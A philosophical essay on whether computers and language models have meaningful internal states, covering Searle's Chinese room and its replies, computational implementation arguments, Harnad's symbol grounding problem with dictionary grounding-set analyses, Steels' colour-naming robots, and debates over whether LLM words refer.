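In *Intentionality and Cognitivism*, McClamrock (1984) reports a case from the philosopher Georges Rey that supports (3) without relying on what the man in the Chinese room would understand. On Wednesday a computer works through some punched cards, and President Carter reads the holes as being about Brezhnev, Vienna and 100-megaton bombs. On Thursday the computer goes through the same states, and the chess player Boris Spassky reads the same holes as pieces and moves. Nothing in the computer has changed, so its program can't be what made the symbols about bombs on Wednesday. A defender of strong AI could say that the symbols were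 really about some third thing on both days, but it is hard to see how the program would determine what that thing was.

### The system and the robot

Some critics at Berkeley replied that the man is only part of a system, which also includes the rule book, the scratch paper and the stock of characters. They argued that the whole system understands Chinese even though the man doesn't. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and the characters, do all the calculations in his head and work outdoors. He would then contain the entire system and still not understand a word of Chinese.

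A critic might say that the man now contains two subsystems, one that understands English and another that understands Chinese. Searle replied that the two aren't remotely alike, because the English one knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that "squoggle squoggle" comes after "squiggle squiggle".

Searle assumed that if the man doesn't understand Chinese, nothing inside him does. This kind of reasoning isn't reliable, since a pregnant woman can be awake while the child inside her is asleep. But he also asked why anyone should believe that the second subsystem understands Chinese. The only evidence is that it gives the right answers, and the dispute is over whether right answers are enough. If they were, he thought, it would be hard to deny that his stomach understands something too, because it also has inputs, outputs and a process in between that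 somebody could describe as a program. So the systems reply shows that the man's ignorance doesn't settle whether the system understands Chinese, but it doesn't explain what would connect the Chinese word for hamburgers with hamburgers.

The robot reply, which Searle heard at Yale, proposes connecting the symbols to the world by putting the computer inside a robot with a television camera, arms and legs, so that it can walk about, hammer nails and eat. Searle first pointed out that anyone who makes this reply concedes his main claim, that thinking isn't only a matter of manipulating symbols. He then imagined himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he hands out move the arms and legs. But he doesn't know this and only follows the rules as before, so he concluded that the robot has no intentional states.

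Searle was right that explaining a symbol's content by its link to the world concedes that symbols alone are not enough. Horst discusses a computer that writes "My, but it's dark in here!" whenever the lights go out. If those words are about the dark, their link with the lights is part of the explanation, but the computational theory of mind was supposed to explain content by symbols alone.

Searle's second answer is much weaker. The man in the robot does the work of a processor or a set of nerve cells, and nobody expects the cells in the farmer's brain to know that their signals come from her eyes. On a causal or functional theory, the robot's state could be about a cow even if no part of the robot knew where the state came from.

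The philosopher William Lycan made a similar point in a commentary on Searle's article. He said that brain states don't get their content from their formal properties alone either, but partly from the things that cause them. Searle rejected this because he thought that what happens inside the brain is enough to give them content. He argued that he could have exactly the same experience of a tree if there were no tree, or if he were a brain in a vat. But as McClamrock points out, a brain that had once been in a body might still owe its content to the trees it had seen. Searle has to say that a brain would have the same thoughts even if it had always been in a vat. Anyone who denies that Swampman has thoughts will deny this too. McClamrock suspects that Searle was relying on the idea that content comes from consciousness. If so, his answer to the robot reply depends on that theory.

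### Programs and machines

At the end of the article, Searle asked whether a machine could think, and answered that it obviously could, because people are machines. He thought that an artefact could also think if it duplicated the relevant causes, perhaps with a different chemistry. He allowed that a digital computer could think too, since he believed that a brain, like everything else, can be described as running a program. But he denied that anything could think solely because it was running the right program.

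The Chinese room doesn't prove that computers lack original intentionality. Besides running a program, a computer is a physical object with a history and connections to other things, and the argument doesn't rule out that any of these could make its states about something. Searle claimed that whatever intentionality a computer seems to have is entirely in the minds of its programmers and users. This would follow only if nothing about a computer mattered except its program.

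Searle argued that any property a computer doesn't need to run its program is irrelevant to the program, because the same program could run on something without that property. In principle, one could build a computer out of a roll of toilet paper and a pile of small stones. But a property the program doesn't need may still affect whether the machine thinks. Searle also said that paper and stones are the wrong kind of stuff, and that only something with the same causal powers as a brain could have intentionality. He didn't say which powers these were, so he gave no reason to think that a computer with cameras and a long history of learning must lack them.

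Searle also warned against confusing a simulation with the real thing. Nobody gets wet in a computer simulation of a rainstorm, and he saw no more reason to think that a simulation of understanding understands anything. However, a computer that simulates a waiter adding up a bill also seems to add up the bill, so the comparison fails if understanding is more like adding than like rain. Searle's second argument challenges this example, because it implies that the computer counts as adding only relative to the people who use it.

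### A circuit that computes AND or OR

Searle gave the second argument in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, his presidential address to the Pacific Division of the American Philosophical Association in March 1990. According to the standard definition, computing is manipulating symbols. But a symbol can consist of ink, chalk or an electrical charge, and physics doesn't say what makes something a symbol or what makes two things the same symbol. Searle inferred that people don't discover computations in a physical system but assign them to it. As he put it in The New York Review of Books, the Chinese room had shown that "semantics is not intrinsic to syntax", and his new point was that "syntax is not intrinsic to physics". (By "intrinsic" he means here that a thing has a feature whether or not anyone interprets it.)

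A simple circuit with two input wires and one output wire illustrates the point. The voltage on each wire is either high or low, and the output is high only when both inputs are high. The last two columns of the table show two ways to translate the voltages into digits.

| First input | Second input | Output | High counts as 1 | High counts as 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
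| low | high | low | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| high | low | low | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| high | high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |

If high counts as 1, the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1, so the circuit computes AND. If high counts as 0, the output is 1 when at least one input is 1, so the same circuit computes OR. Nobody could tell which it computes by measuring the voltages. An engineer has to choose a translation, and either would work equally well.

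If thinking is computing, and something computes AND rather than OR only because somebody interprets it that way, then a person's brain needs an interpreter before that person can think. Thomas Nagel raised this problem in his review of Searle's *The Rediscovery of the Mind* in The New York Review of Books, asking who the user of the brain is supposed to be. It could be another person or a homunculus, a little person inside the head. But interpreting is also thinking, so if all thinking is computing, the interpreter's brain needs an interpreter too.

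Searle's second argument raises the regress again, this time about what makes something a symbol at all. The first regress was about what symbols mean, and a philosopher like Fodor could stop it by saying that mental symbols get their content from causes. That answer works only if there are symbols in the head. If Searle is right, nothing in the head is a symbol until somebody interprets it as one. One could say instead that causes give content directly to brain states, but this would no longer explain thought as computation.

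### Adding even numbers

Horst argues that a symbol can't get its meaning merely from the fact that somebody could interpret it, because that condition is far too easy to meet. A symbol is interpretable in principle as meaning P if some way of pairing symbols with meanings pairs it with P, and such a pairing always exists. If this made Jones's mental symbol about Lincoln, it would also make it about the number two and the Crimean War, and all his beliefs would be about everything. The condition wouldn't explain much either, since someone who asks why Jones's thought is about Lincoln learns nothing from hearing that the symbol could be paired with Lincoln.

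Horst argues that a computer's symbols have no fixed meaning even when they are considered in their systematic relations to one another, rather than one at a time. He describes a machine with three stores, each holding a string of binary digits, in which the first two strings determine the third. If the first two are 11 and 10, for example, the third is 101. In ordinary binary notation this means that 3 + 2 = 5. But if every string stands for twice its usual number, it means that 6 + 4 = 10, which is also true. The machine can therefore equally well be adding whole numbers or adding only even ones.

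The way the machine works rules out some interpretations. If 101 stood for seven and the other strings kept their usual meanings, the sum would be wrong. But many others remain, and Horst adds that any formal system has a consistent interpretation on which it is about numbers. If a consistent interpretation were enough for content, everybody's thoughts would always be about numbers.

Horst also argues that the idea of interpretability presupposes an interpreter. Before a mark can stand for anything, it has to be a symbol of a certain type, such as a letter A, and he holds that such types exist only by convention. This argument is close to Searle's second and faces some of the same replies.

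### Arithmetic salad

Haugeland gives a good reason to think that interpretations aren't so cheap. He imagines finding a machine that prints strings like these:

=5=1÷

84−1×5=

If the characters have their usual meanings, the machine's output is what Haugeland calls "arithmetic salad". The machine uses fifteen characters, the ten digits and five signs, and there are over a trillion ways to redistribute their usual meanings among them. Under one of these, the first string means 9 ÷ 9 = 8, which at least looks like an equation but is false, as are the machine's other outputs. Under another, the first string means 1 + 1 = 2, the second means 8 − 4 = 3 + 1, and the other outputs Haugeland lists are also true.

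An interpretation like this is a rare and useful discovery. Suppose the machine has printed "7401" and is about to print one more character. On the successful interpretation, "7401" means "9 − 6 =", so the next character should be "×", which stands for three. The unsuccessful interpretation would not help us predict it. Haugeland thinks an interpretation has to make sense of what it interprets, and that a scheme that produces only random falsehoods is not really an interpretation.

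This restores the difference between reading a system's symbols correctly and making something up. It also counts against some odd interpretations of Horst's machine. Suppose the machine also multiplies and gives 12 as the product of 3 and 4. If every numeral stands for twice its usual number, this means that 6 × 8 = 24, which is false. Someone could save the interpretation by taking the multiplication sign to mean half the product, but this is contrived in the same way as quaddition, and David Lewis would presumably have called it less natural.

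Horst accepts that good interpretations are rare, but he thinks Haugeland has explained only what makes a system suitable for an interpretation, not how its symbols come to have one. A glove may fit only one woman in the village and still not belong to her. The objection is fair if the symbols are supposed to get their meaning from a good fit alone.

For Haugeland, an interpretation has to make sense not only of how a system's symbols fit together but also, if the machine has sensors, of how it responds to its surroundings. If a symbol regularly appears when a rabbit runs past, an interpretation on which it means "Lo, a flaming giraffe" is probably wrong. This second requirement gives a better answer to Horst because it depends on how the system is connected to the world, but for the same reason it brings back the robot reply.

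### What a wall can't do

Searle claimed in 1992 that the wall behind him was running WordStar, a word-processing program. Hilary Putnam had tried in 1988 to prove the more general claim that every ordinary physical system realises every finite automaton (Shagrir, *Computation Implementation Cognition*). A finite automaton is an abstract machine with a limited number of states and rules for moving between them. If Putnam was right, a rock has the same functional organisation as a human being.

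The proof starts with an automaton that switches back and forth between two states, A and B. A rock is never in exactly the same physical state twice, so we can give its states at four successive moments different labels, r1, r2, r3 and r4. If we define A as "r1 or r3" and B as "r2 or r4", the rock goes from A to B, back to A and then to B again, just as the automaton does.

*Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers 1996) argues that this isn't enough. Chalmers objects that states like "r1 or r3" are arbitrary, and that the rock doesn't satisfy the right conditionals. A system implements an automaton only if, for any given state and input, it would go into the state that the rules require, including in situations that never arise. We know only what the rock did at four moments, and it might have done something else if it had been warmer or colder. Implementing WordStar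 is far more demanding, because the system has to respond correctly to any key a user might press, and a wall doesn't respond to keys at all. In *On implementing a computation* (1994), Chalmers says that a system implements a computation if its causal structure mirrors the computation's formal structure.

Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, replied with a weaker claim than Putnam's, that during any limited period every open physical system goes through a series of states that matches one run of a program. Chalmers can accept this, because his account requires more than one run. Bishop also needs the claim in his title, that it makes no difference what a system would have done in other circumstances. This may be plausible for a conscious experience that is happening now, but it is much less plausible for computation, since a calculator that could produce the right answer to only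 one sum couldn't add.

So Chalmers seems to be right about rocks and walls. But his test doesn't determine whether the circuit computes AND or OR, because the circuit would give the correct output for every input under both translations. Shagrir argues that systems that implement several automata at once are a problem for the view that the right computation is enough for a mind, because on that view a single system might have several different minds.

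Chalmers could reply that AND and OR have the same structure with 0 and 1 exchanged, and that the circuit has this structure whether or not anyone is looking. This is less convincing if the circuit has three voltages, and its output is high when both inputs are high, low when both are low, and medium otherwise. If high counts as 1 and both medium and low count as 0, the circuit computes AND. If medium counts as 1 instead, it computes OR, without any exchange of 0 and 1. But both patterns are really there in the circuit's behavior, and a rock has neither. Chalmers therefore restores facts about computation that don't depend on an observer, although more than one may hold for the same machine.

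### Computers without meaning

The regress one level down also assumes that computing requires symbols in the ordinary sense of things that stand for something. Haugeland defines computing without this assumption. He compares a formal system to a game in which players move tokens from a starting position according to rules. One example is a solitaire game in which a player jumps pegs over one another and removes the ones jumped over. He shows that one could play essentially the same game with thirty-three dominoes and two baskets, because every position and move in one version corresponds to a position and move in the other. The pegs and dominoes don't mean anything. On this definition, a computer is a device that automatically makes the moves of some formal system.

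Haugeland can also explain what makes two tokens the same symbol. In some chess sets every pawn is a different figure, but they are all pawns because the rules let them make the same moves. Similarly, 4.8 volts and 5.1 volts can count as the same symbol in a circuit that responds to them the same way. This answers Searle's point that physics doesn't mention symbols, since a device can sort voltages into types by how it reacts to them, without anyone interpreting it.

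Nagel points out that a machine doesn't follow rules as a person does, and only behaves according to the laws of physics. But Haugeland's definition requires only that its behavior conform to the rules. The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini adds that manipulating its states in this way has to be the machine's function, which explains how it can make a mistake in a calculation. The function may come from a designer, but if Millikan is right about functions, it could also come from natural selection, so a brain could be a computer without having a user.

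These accounts stop the second regress, but only by separating computation from meaning. Searle had already said in 1980 that the symbols in a program "don't symbolize anything", and Haugeland's pegs don't either, so the accounts are no objection to the Chinese room argument. They also don't determine what a machine's states refer to outside the machine. The computer in Rey's example has the same causal structure on Wednesday and Thursday, and by Haugeland's test its symbols would be the same on both days.

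The circuit's symbols are not yet connected to anything outside it. Suppose the farmer connects it to two gates, so that each input is high when its gate is shut, and uses the output to run the milking pump. On the AND reading, the pump runs only if both gates are shut. On the OR reading, it stays off if at least one gate is open. These are two ways of stating the same fact, so it no longer matters which reading we choose. But the circuit is now about gates only because the farmer has wired it to them, and perhaps because she wants to keep her cows in during milking. Connecting symbols to things without relying on somebody like her is the task Stevan Harnad called the symbol grounding problem.

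## The symbol grounding problem

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, the psychologist Harnad (1990) asked how the meanings of a machine's symbols could be intrinsic to the machine rather than "parasitic on the meanings in our heads". By "intrinsic" he meant roughly what Haugeland meant by "original".

Harnad took the problem from Searle's Chinese room, but according to *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) the two disagreed in important ways. Searle directed his argument at both programs that manipulate symbols by rules and neural networks, which learn by adjusting the strengths of many connections. Harnad directed his only at the programs, and he thought that the problem could have a solution and that neural networks might be part of it.

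### Chinese from a Chinese dictionary

Suppose a woman who knows no Chinese tries to learn it from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. Every word she looks up leads only to more Chinese characters. Harnad thought she might just possibly succeed if Chinese were her second language, since scholars who already had a language and knew a good deal about the world have deciphered ancient languages. But nobody could learn Chinese as a first language this way, and he thought a program with only symbols is in the same position as someone trying to do so.

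This regress of definitions leads from one word to another, whereas the regress of conventions leads from a symbol to the people who use it, and then to whatever gives their thoughts content. Because a dictionary has a finite number of words, anyone who keeps looking them up will eventually come back to words she has already looked up, which helps her no more than an endless series of definitions would.

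Ending the first regress doesn't necessarily end the second. A child who learns "cow" when her mother points at a cow hasn't learned it from other words, but she could already see the cow. For a machine to have meanings of its own, it must be able to connect symbols with things without already understanding anything.

Müller (2009) argues in *Symbol grounding in computational systems* that this is a particular difficulty for the language of thought. If thinking consists of operations on meaningful symbols, a system must have meaningful symbols before it can think, so it can't acquire its first ones by thinking. He concludes that they would have to be innate, as Fodor believed. This leaves open what gives them their meaning.

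### Horses, stripes and zebras

Fodor held that symbols get their meaning from being connected to the world in the right way. Harnad thought this understated how hard it is to make the connection. To connect "horse" with horses, a system has to distinguish horses from mules and donkeys, at any distance and from any side. He proposed that a system could do this in four steps.

1. A horse casts a shape on the retina, and the system keeps a copy of that shape, which Harnad calls an iconic representation. By comparing copies, the system can tell how alike two animals look without knowing what either of them is.
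2. The copies don't show which animals are horses, because the shapes of horses blend into those of mules. The system therefore needs a detector that ignores most of each copy and responds only to features that separate horses from whatever it might confuse them with. Harnad calls the detector's output a categorical representation. A few detectors may be innate, but a neural network could learn the rest from examples and feedback.
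3. The system attaches a name, "horse", to the detector's output. This is an elementary symbol.
4. The system combines names into descriptions. If it has detectors for horses and for stripes, it can define "zebra" as "horse" and "stripes", and then recognise the first zebra it meets.

Harnad and Angelo Cangelosi, who researches robots and language, later tried the last step with colleagues on a small neural network. Taddeo and Floridi's *Solving the Symbol Grounding Problem* (2005) describes the network, which had an artificial retina of 49 units. It first learned to sort circles, ellipses, squares and rectangles, then learned their names, and finally learned new words through combinations such as "square is symmetric". The experimenters called the first way of learning "sensorimotor toil" and the last "symbolic theft", because a learner who gets a category from other people's words doesn't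 have to work it out.

Harnad denied that the horse symbol has its meaning by the end of the third step. He said that the copy on the retina no more means a horse than a camera's image does, and that a system that produces "horse" whenever it detects a horse has only a set of labels. In his view, the labels acquire meaning when the system can combine them systematically into propositions, such as that a zebra is a striped horse. This seems too strict. Vervet monkeys don't combine their alarm calls in this way, yet there is a good case that the leopard call is false when no leopard is near.

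### How few words are enough

If "zebra" can inherit its connection to the world from "horse" and "stripes", a system may need to learn only a few words directly. *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries* (Vincent-Lamarre, Blondin Massé, Harnad and colleagues, 2014) worked out how few. It treated a dictionary as a graph, with an arrow from each word to every word it helps define. A grounding set is a set of words from which someone could learn all the others by looking up definitions in the right order.

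Suppose a dictionary has only five words.

| Word | Words in its definition |
|---|---|
| A | B, C |
| B | A |
| C | D |
| D | C |
| E | A, D |

Someone who knows A and C can learn B from A, D from C, and then E from A and D, so A and C form a grounding set. A single word is never enough, because the dictionary contains two separate circles. A and B each appear in the other's definition, and C and D define each other. Someone who knows only A can learn B but not C or D. Someone who knows only C can learn D but not A or B, because each requires the other. Knowing E doesn't help, because no definition uses it. A grounding set must include at least one word from every circle, so this dictionary has four smallest grounding sets: {A, C}, {A, D}, {B, C} and {B, D}.

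The graph has two other parts that matter for real dictionaries, the kernel and the core. The kernel is what remains after we repeatedly remove every word that defines no other word. Here we remove only E, which leaves A, B, C and D. The core is, roughly, the large group of words within the kernel that all lead to one another and whose definitions use no words from outside the group. In the small dictionary it is C and D. A and B form what the researchers call a satellite, because the definition of A depends on C.

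Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues analysed four English dictionaries in this way.

| Dictionary | Words counted | Kernel | Core | Smallest grounding set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 25,132 | 2,241 | 2,009 | 373 |
| Longman | 31,026 | 2,326 | 1,786 | 452 |
| WordNet | 85,195 | 9,802 | 6,392 | 1,094 |
| Merriam-Webster | 91,388 | 10,955 | 7,977 | 1,396 |

The last two grounding sets may not be quite the smallest possible, because even several days of computing gave only a nearly optimal answer. Even so, each set contains only about one word in seventy. The Cambridge and Longman dictionaries are for people with limited English, and their editors meant to define everything with 2,000 common words, though they didn't keep to this strictly. In principle, fewer than 500 would have been enough. The words in the kernel also tend to be more frequent than the rest, and people tend to learn them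 at a younger age, although the differences aren't very large.

These figures depend on drastic simplifications. The researchers counted only the first meaning of each word, left out words like "if" and "of", and treated each definition as an unordered list of words, so "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" would be the same definition. Nobody could therefore really read the Cambridge dictionary after learning 373 words. Counting every meaning would also be difficult because, as *Approaching the Source of Symbol Grounding with Confluent Reductions* (2025) points out, it would require a way to identify which meaning of a word each definition uses.

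A smallest grounding set may also include words that no one could learn by looking and touching. The core words were less concrete than the satellite words, and every smallest set the researchers found included some of both. A robot would need a grounding set of words it could learn through its senses, and this set might be much larger. The researchers think that people have to learn their first words from experience, but that they mix experience and definitions throughout their lives, rather than learning a few hundred words from experience and all the others from definitions. An English speaker can learn "Schadenfreude" from the definition "glee at another's misfortune", but she probably learned "glee" from seeing gleeful people.

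The calculation makes Harnad's proposal look more practical, because it suggests that most words could be connected to the world through a small number of others. But it can't show whether connecting those few words to things gives them meaning.

### Robots that name colours

Steels (2008), in *The symbol grounding problem has been solved, so what's next?*, claimed that some robots had already made connections of the right kind. Shakey, a robot from the early 1970s, could obey an order to go into the next room and approach the big pyramid in the corner. But Steels conceded that its meanings came from its programmers, who had worked out what "big" and "pyramid" should amount to for a robot. He said the same of robots that learn words from examples chosen by people. He thought a real solution would need robots that develop both their categories and their words by themselves.

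In his colour guessing game, two robots walk up to a table of coloured samples. One of them, the speaker, picks a sample and looks for a colour category that fits only that sample. If it has no such category, it creates one. If it has no word for the category, it makes one up from random syllables, such as "wabado". The second robot guesses which sample the word refers to and points to it. The game succeeds if the speaker picked that sample. After a success, both robots strengthen the link between the word and the category and weaken competing links. After a failure, they weaken the link they used. They also adjust their categories according to how well the categories have worked in the game.

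The players start without any words or colour categories. In one experiment, 20 agents (the programs that control the robots) came to succeed in almost every game. Steels could study this many agents with few robots because he could load one agent after another into the same body.

In Skyrms's model the states of the world are fixed in advance, and the players only have to match signals to them. Steels's agents also have to divide up the colours, and talking to each other affects how they do it. When they only practised telling samples apart, without talking, their categories differed much more from one agent to another.

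Steels concluded that the problem was solved, because nobody had given the robots the words or their meanings. By Harnad's 1990 standard this was premature, since "wabado" is only a label for a colour and the robots don't use it to build descriptions. Steels also mentions experiments with words for spatial relations and with some grammatical structure. But Cangelosi, in *Solutions and Open Challenges for the Symbol Grounding Problem*, judged that the step from labels to relations among symbols still needed the most research.

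Müller (2015), in *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?*, raises a more basic objection. The robots improve because the programmers chose a rule that strengthens a word after a correct guess. He asks who a correct guess is a success for, since it seems to matter only to the people running the experiment.

### Help from the designers

Three years before Steels announced his solution, Taddeo and Floridi proposed the zero semantical commitment condition, which would rule out help of this kind. Under this condition, a system may have sensors, a memory and the ability to compute, but it may not start with any meanings or receive them from anyone who already has some. Taddeo and Floridi examined eight attempts to solve the problem and concluded that all eight broke the condition.

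Taddeo and Floridi argue that Harnad's detectors violate the zero semantical commitment condition, which rules out supplying a system with meanings from outside, because somebody has to choose the neural network's examples and tell it when it is right. Some networks learn without a teacher, but they still have built-in biases, and people have to check whether the groups the networks find make sense. Ron Sun's program CLARION learns from rewards, but the programmer decides what to reward. Sun suggested that programs might instead evolve their own interests, and Taddeo and Floridi answered that the programmer would still choose the formula that determines which programs survive.

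They also considered Paul Vogt's earlier version of the guessing game. Vogt assumed that robots that could construct symbols would use them meaningfully, so the game could explain at most how they came to share a vocabulary. Sharing symbols doesn't give them meaning, just as several people can't learn Chinese from a Chinese dictionary if one person can't.

The objection to Vogt is fair, but it is much less clear that rewards and selected examples bring in meaning from outside. A shepherd who breeds and trains a dog to find lost sheep does not give its perceptions their meaning, just as a teacher does not give her pupil's beliefs their meaning. Likewise, a reward in a computer is a number that changes the program's later behaviour, however anyone interprets it. By contrast, if a programmer decides that a state stands for horses and connects it to nothing else, it stands for horses only because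 of her decision.

If rewards and lessons broke the condition, children would break it too, since they are born liking sweet things and learn words from adults who already know what the words mean. Taddeo and Floridi could reply that they weren't setting a test for children. They wanted an explanation of how a system could come to have meanings at all, and an explanation can't show that if it assumes meanings from the start. This demand is reasonable, and it also makes the regress of conventions vicious. But a robot might have original intentionality even if people who already had it helped the robot acquire it.

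Müller thinks that nothing could meet the condition as Taddeo and Floridi apply it. Symbols have meaning only if there are right and wrong ways to use them, and he thinks this requires a system with goals. He tests the condition against a solution that Taddeo and Floridi later offered, in which a machine's symbols get their meaning from internal states linked to its actions. One such machine follows walls. If it is trying to follow them, it has a goal, which by their own standard must have come from somewhere. If it isn't trying to do anything, it is like a sunflower turning towards the sun, and they agree that sunflowers have no meanings.

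The best way out of this dilemma is to allow goals. Müller himself says that plants and single-celled organisms have goals without having meanings, so having a goal doesn't require having meanings. On a theory like Millikan's, this also suggests an answer to Müller's question about the guessing game, because a correct guess doesn't have to be a success to anyone. The word "wabado" stays in use because it has led hearers to samples of a certain colour, and this may be enough to give it the function of doing so, even though programmers set up the process. Whether such a function amounts to a meaning is the same question that arises for the frog.

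### What a sensor adds

A sensor on its own gives a symbol something to vary with. If a camera makes a symbol appear whenever a horse goes by, the symbol is connected to horses, but nothing in that connection makes it a mistake when a cow triggers the symbol. The connection therefore doesn't solve Fodor's disjunction problem. *How the symbol grounding of living organisms can be realized* (2015) makes the related point that Harnad's problem concerns how symbols refer to physical things, which is narrower than the general problem of aboutness.

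Harnad's detectors have also been shaped by feedback. Some of it may come from a teacher who says "no, that's a cow", in which case the teacher's judgement may seem to set the standard. Feedback can also come from the consequences of acting. Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues describe categorising more broadly, as doing the right thing with the right kind of thing, such as eating it or keeping away from it. An animal that eats a poisonous mushroom discovers its mistake without being told. A machine could learn in the same way if its mistakes damaged it or left it short of power. Its sensors would help determine what its symbols were connected to, and its history of success and failure would explain why some of its responses were mistakes.

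*What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) reports Harnad's more recent view that training a program on pictures as well as text only replaces the Chinese-Chinese dictionary with a Chinese-image dictionary, because the program receives the pictures, too, as statistically encoded data. The encoding can't be the whole problem, since the eye also turns light into signals. A better reason for his view may be that a stored picture of a mushroom stays the same whatever the program does with it, whereas a robot that picks the mushroom can learn that it was wrong.

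### What grounding leaves out

Harnad thought that if a system could sort, name and describe all the things its symbols refer to, its meanings would be its own. But he warned at the end of his 1990 article that this wouldn't guarantee that it had "subjective meaning".

He explained this more fully in *Language Writ Large* (Harnad 2024), a dialogue with a chatbot. Alan Turing's original test requires a machine to converse in writing so well that nobody can tell it from a person. Harnad prefers a harder version, in which a robot must also be able to do whatever people can do with the things they talk about. He thinks Searle's argument works against a machine that passes only the written test, since Searle could carry out its whole program and still not understand Chinese. But seeing and moving require real sensors and limbs, so Searle couldn't do everything the robot does by following rules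 in a room.

This is a good answer to Searle's claim that putting him inside the robot changes nothing. It takes away his reason for saying the robot understands nothing, but it doesn't give a reason for saying the robot does understand. Harnad doesn't offer it as one, because he thinks it feels like something to understand that the cat is on the mat. Even if grounding explained everything a person or a robot can do, he says, we still wouldn't know how or why any of it comes with feeling. Müller divides the problem similarly. The easy problem is to explain and reproduce what meaning enables people to do, and the hard problem is to explain how anything physical comes to mean something, which he thinks involves conscious experience. He recommends working on the easy problem.

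How much this matters for the regress depends on where content comes from. If Millikan is right, the feeling of understanding is a separate puzzle. If content comes from experience, however, a robot without experiences would have symbols that reliably track horses but are about horses only for its users.

Chatbots like the one Harnad talked to learn mainly from text, so they lack a robot's sensors and its opportunities to misidentify a mushroom. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that such systems circumvent the grounding problem rather than solve it, because they rely on texts whose words people have already connected to the world.

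## Whether a language model's internal states are about anything

Suppose the farmer asks a chatbot how her cows digest grass, and its reply includes the sentence "A cow's stomach has four compartments". Does the word "cow" here refer to cows? Was anything inside the machine about cows while it produced the reply? If so, did that thing have original intentionality, or was it about cows only because of what some person thinks or intends? These questions can have different answers. A photocopy of a textbook contains words that refer to cows, though nothing in the photocopier is about them. A frog has no words, but if Millikan is right, it has states that are about food regardless of what anyone thinks or intends.

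A large language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words such as "-ing", and replaces each token with a vector, a long list of numbers. Layers of calculation then adjust each vector according to the surrounding ones, so "bank" gets a different vector near "river" than near "loan". The model uses the resulting vectors to calculate a probability for every token that could come next. In pre-training, the first stage of training, a computer compares these probabilities with the token that actually comes next in a human text. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token, so a higher probability means a smaller penalty. The computer adjusts the model's billions of internal settings slightly to reduce the penalty, and repeats this over hundreds of billions of words. Words that occur in similar contexts end up with similar vectors.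 *The Vector Grounding Problem* observes that these vectors aren't arbitrary or conventional, unlike the symbols in older programs, which typically were. So if a model's vector for "cow" is about cows, this isn't because people agreed that it would be.

### The octopus on the cable

In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system can't learn what words mean from text alone. They imagined two English speakers, stranded on neighbouring islands, who send each other telegraph messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it notices which signals tend to follow which. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering the messages itself. In the version told in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, the castaways may never notice the change. Even so, the octopus has never connected the signal for "coconut"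 with a coconut, and its messages seem to mean something only to the castaways who read them.

Bender and Koller thought that the octopus would be exposed if a castaway asked how to build a coconut catapult, because it wouldn't know what to say. That prediction now looks wrong, since language models often give plausible answers to such questions. But a plausible answer doesn't show that the octopus's messages mean anything, any more than good answers show that the man in the Chinese room understands Chinese.

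The story makes it hard to believe that the octopus understands "coconut", but it doesn't follow that the word refers to nothing when the octopus sends it. A small boy can carry a note about mastitis to the vet without understanding it, and the note is still about mastitis. But his mother wrote the note, and nobody wrote the octopus's messages, so we need another explanation of how the words in those messages could refer.

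### Luke and the ants

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, look for this explanation in the history of the words. Suppose ants at a picnic happen to leave a trail in the sand that looks like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and Luke, who is taking a logic class, texts you the same sentence. The ants haven't said anything, but Luke has said something false about the mathematician Peano, because it was Gödel who proved this.

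Luke's message is about Peano, though all he has read about Peano is one false sentence. What he believes about Peano is true of Gödel instead. His word refers to Peano because he picked it up from people whose use of it goes back to Peano, much as Putnam's "elm" referred to elms although he couldn't recognise one. Suppose a language model learns from the same sentence and produces the same message. Critics say that the model has access only to the forms of words, and that form doesn't determine reference. Mandelkern and Linzen answer that the forms have a history of use, which can fix what they refer to whether or not the model has access to that history. Reference then depends on whether the model belongs to the community that uses "Peano" for Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to have a decisive argument that it does, but they think a system that converses in ordinary ways looks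 more like Luke than like the ants.

One might object that a speaker has to intend to refer to someone. If this means that a name refers to whoever fits the speaker's beliefs, Luke is a counterexample. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) relies on a weaker requirement from Saul Kripke, one of the founders of this approach to reference. To borrow a name, a speaker must intend to use it to refer to the same thing as the people she got it from. Luke presumably has this intention. A model can have it only if some of its states are about people and their words, so on this view we can't settle what its outputs refer to without looking at its internal states.

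Even if Mandelkern and Linzen are right, reference of this kind is derived. Any explanation of why the model's "Peano" refers to Peano has to mention people who thought and talked about him. The same is true of Luke's message, so this doesn't count against machines in particular. But Luke can also see his phone, and his perception of it presumably doesn't get its content from other speakers. The argument about "Peano" doesn't show that a model has anything comparable.

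### Photocopies and new names

The psychologist Alison Gopnik regards language models as a cultural technology, like libraries and printing presses. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, call a version of this view bibliotechnism. It holds that models have no beliefs, desires or intentions, and that their words are meaningful only in the derivative way that words on a photocopy are. Lederman and Mahowald contrast derivative meaning with basic meaning, which only something with beliefs, desires and intentions can give to what it writes. (Basic meaning isn't original intentionality. When a biographer writes "Shakespeare", her word has basic meaning, but its intentionality still derives from her thoughts.)

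Unlike photocopiers, language models write new sentences. Lederman and Mahowald argue that a new sentence can still have derivative meaning. They start with a program that copies single words at random from human texts. Each "Shakespeare" it prints refers to Shakespeare, because it is a copy of a word that did. But if the program prints "Shakespeare was born in 1564", they judge that the string as a whole means nothing, because the words came together only by luck. A slightly better program takes that sentence from a human text and replaces the name. It may print "Barack Obama was born in 1564", which is false and therefore meaningful, though perhaps nobody had ever thought it. Because the program reliably keeps the grammatical structure of the original, the words form a meaningful sentence. Lederman and Mahowald argue that much of what large models write is meaningful for similar reasons.

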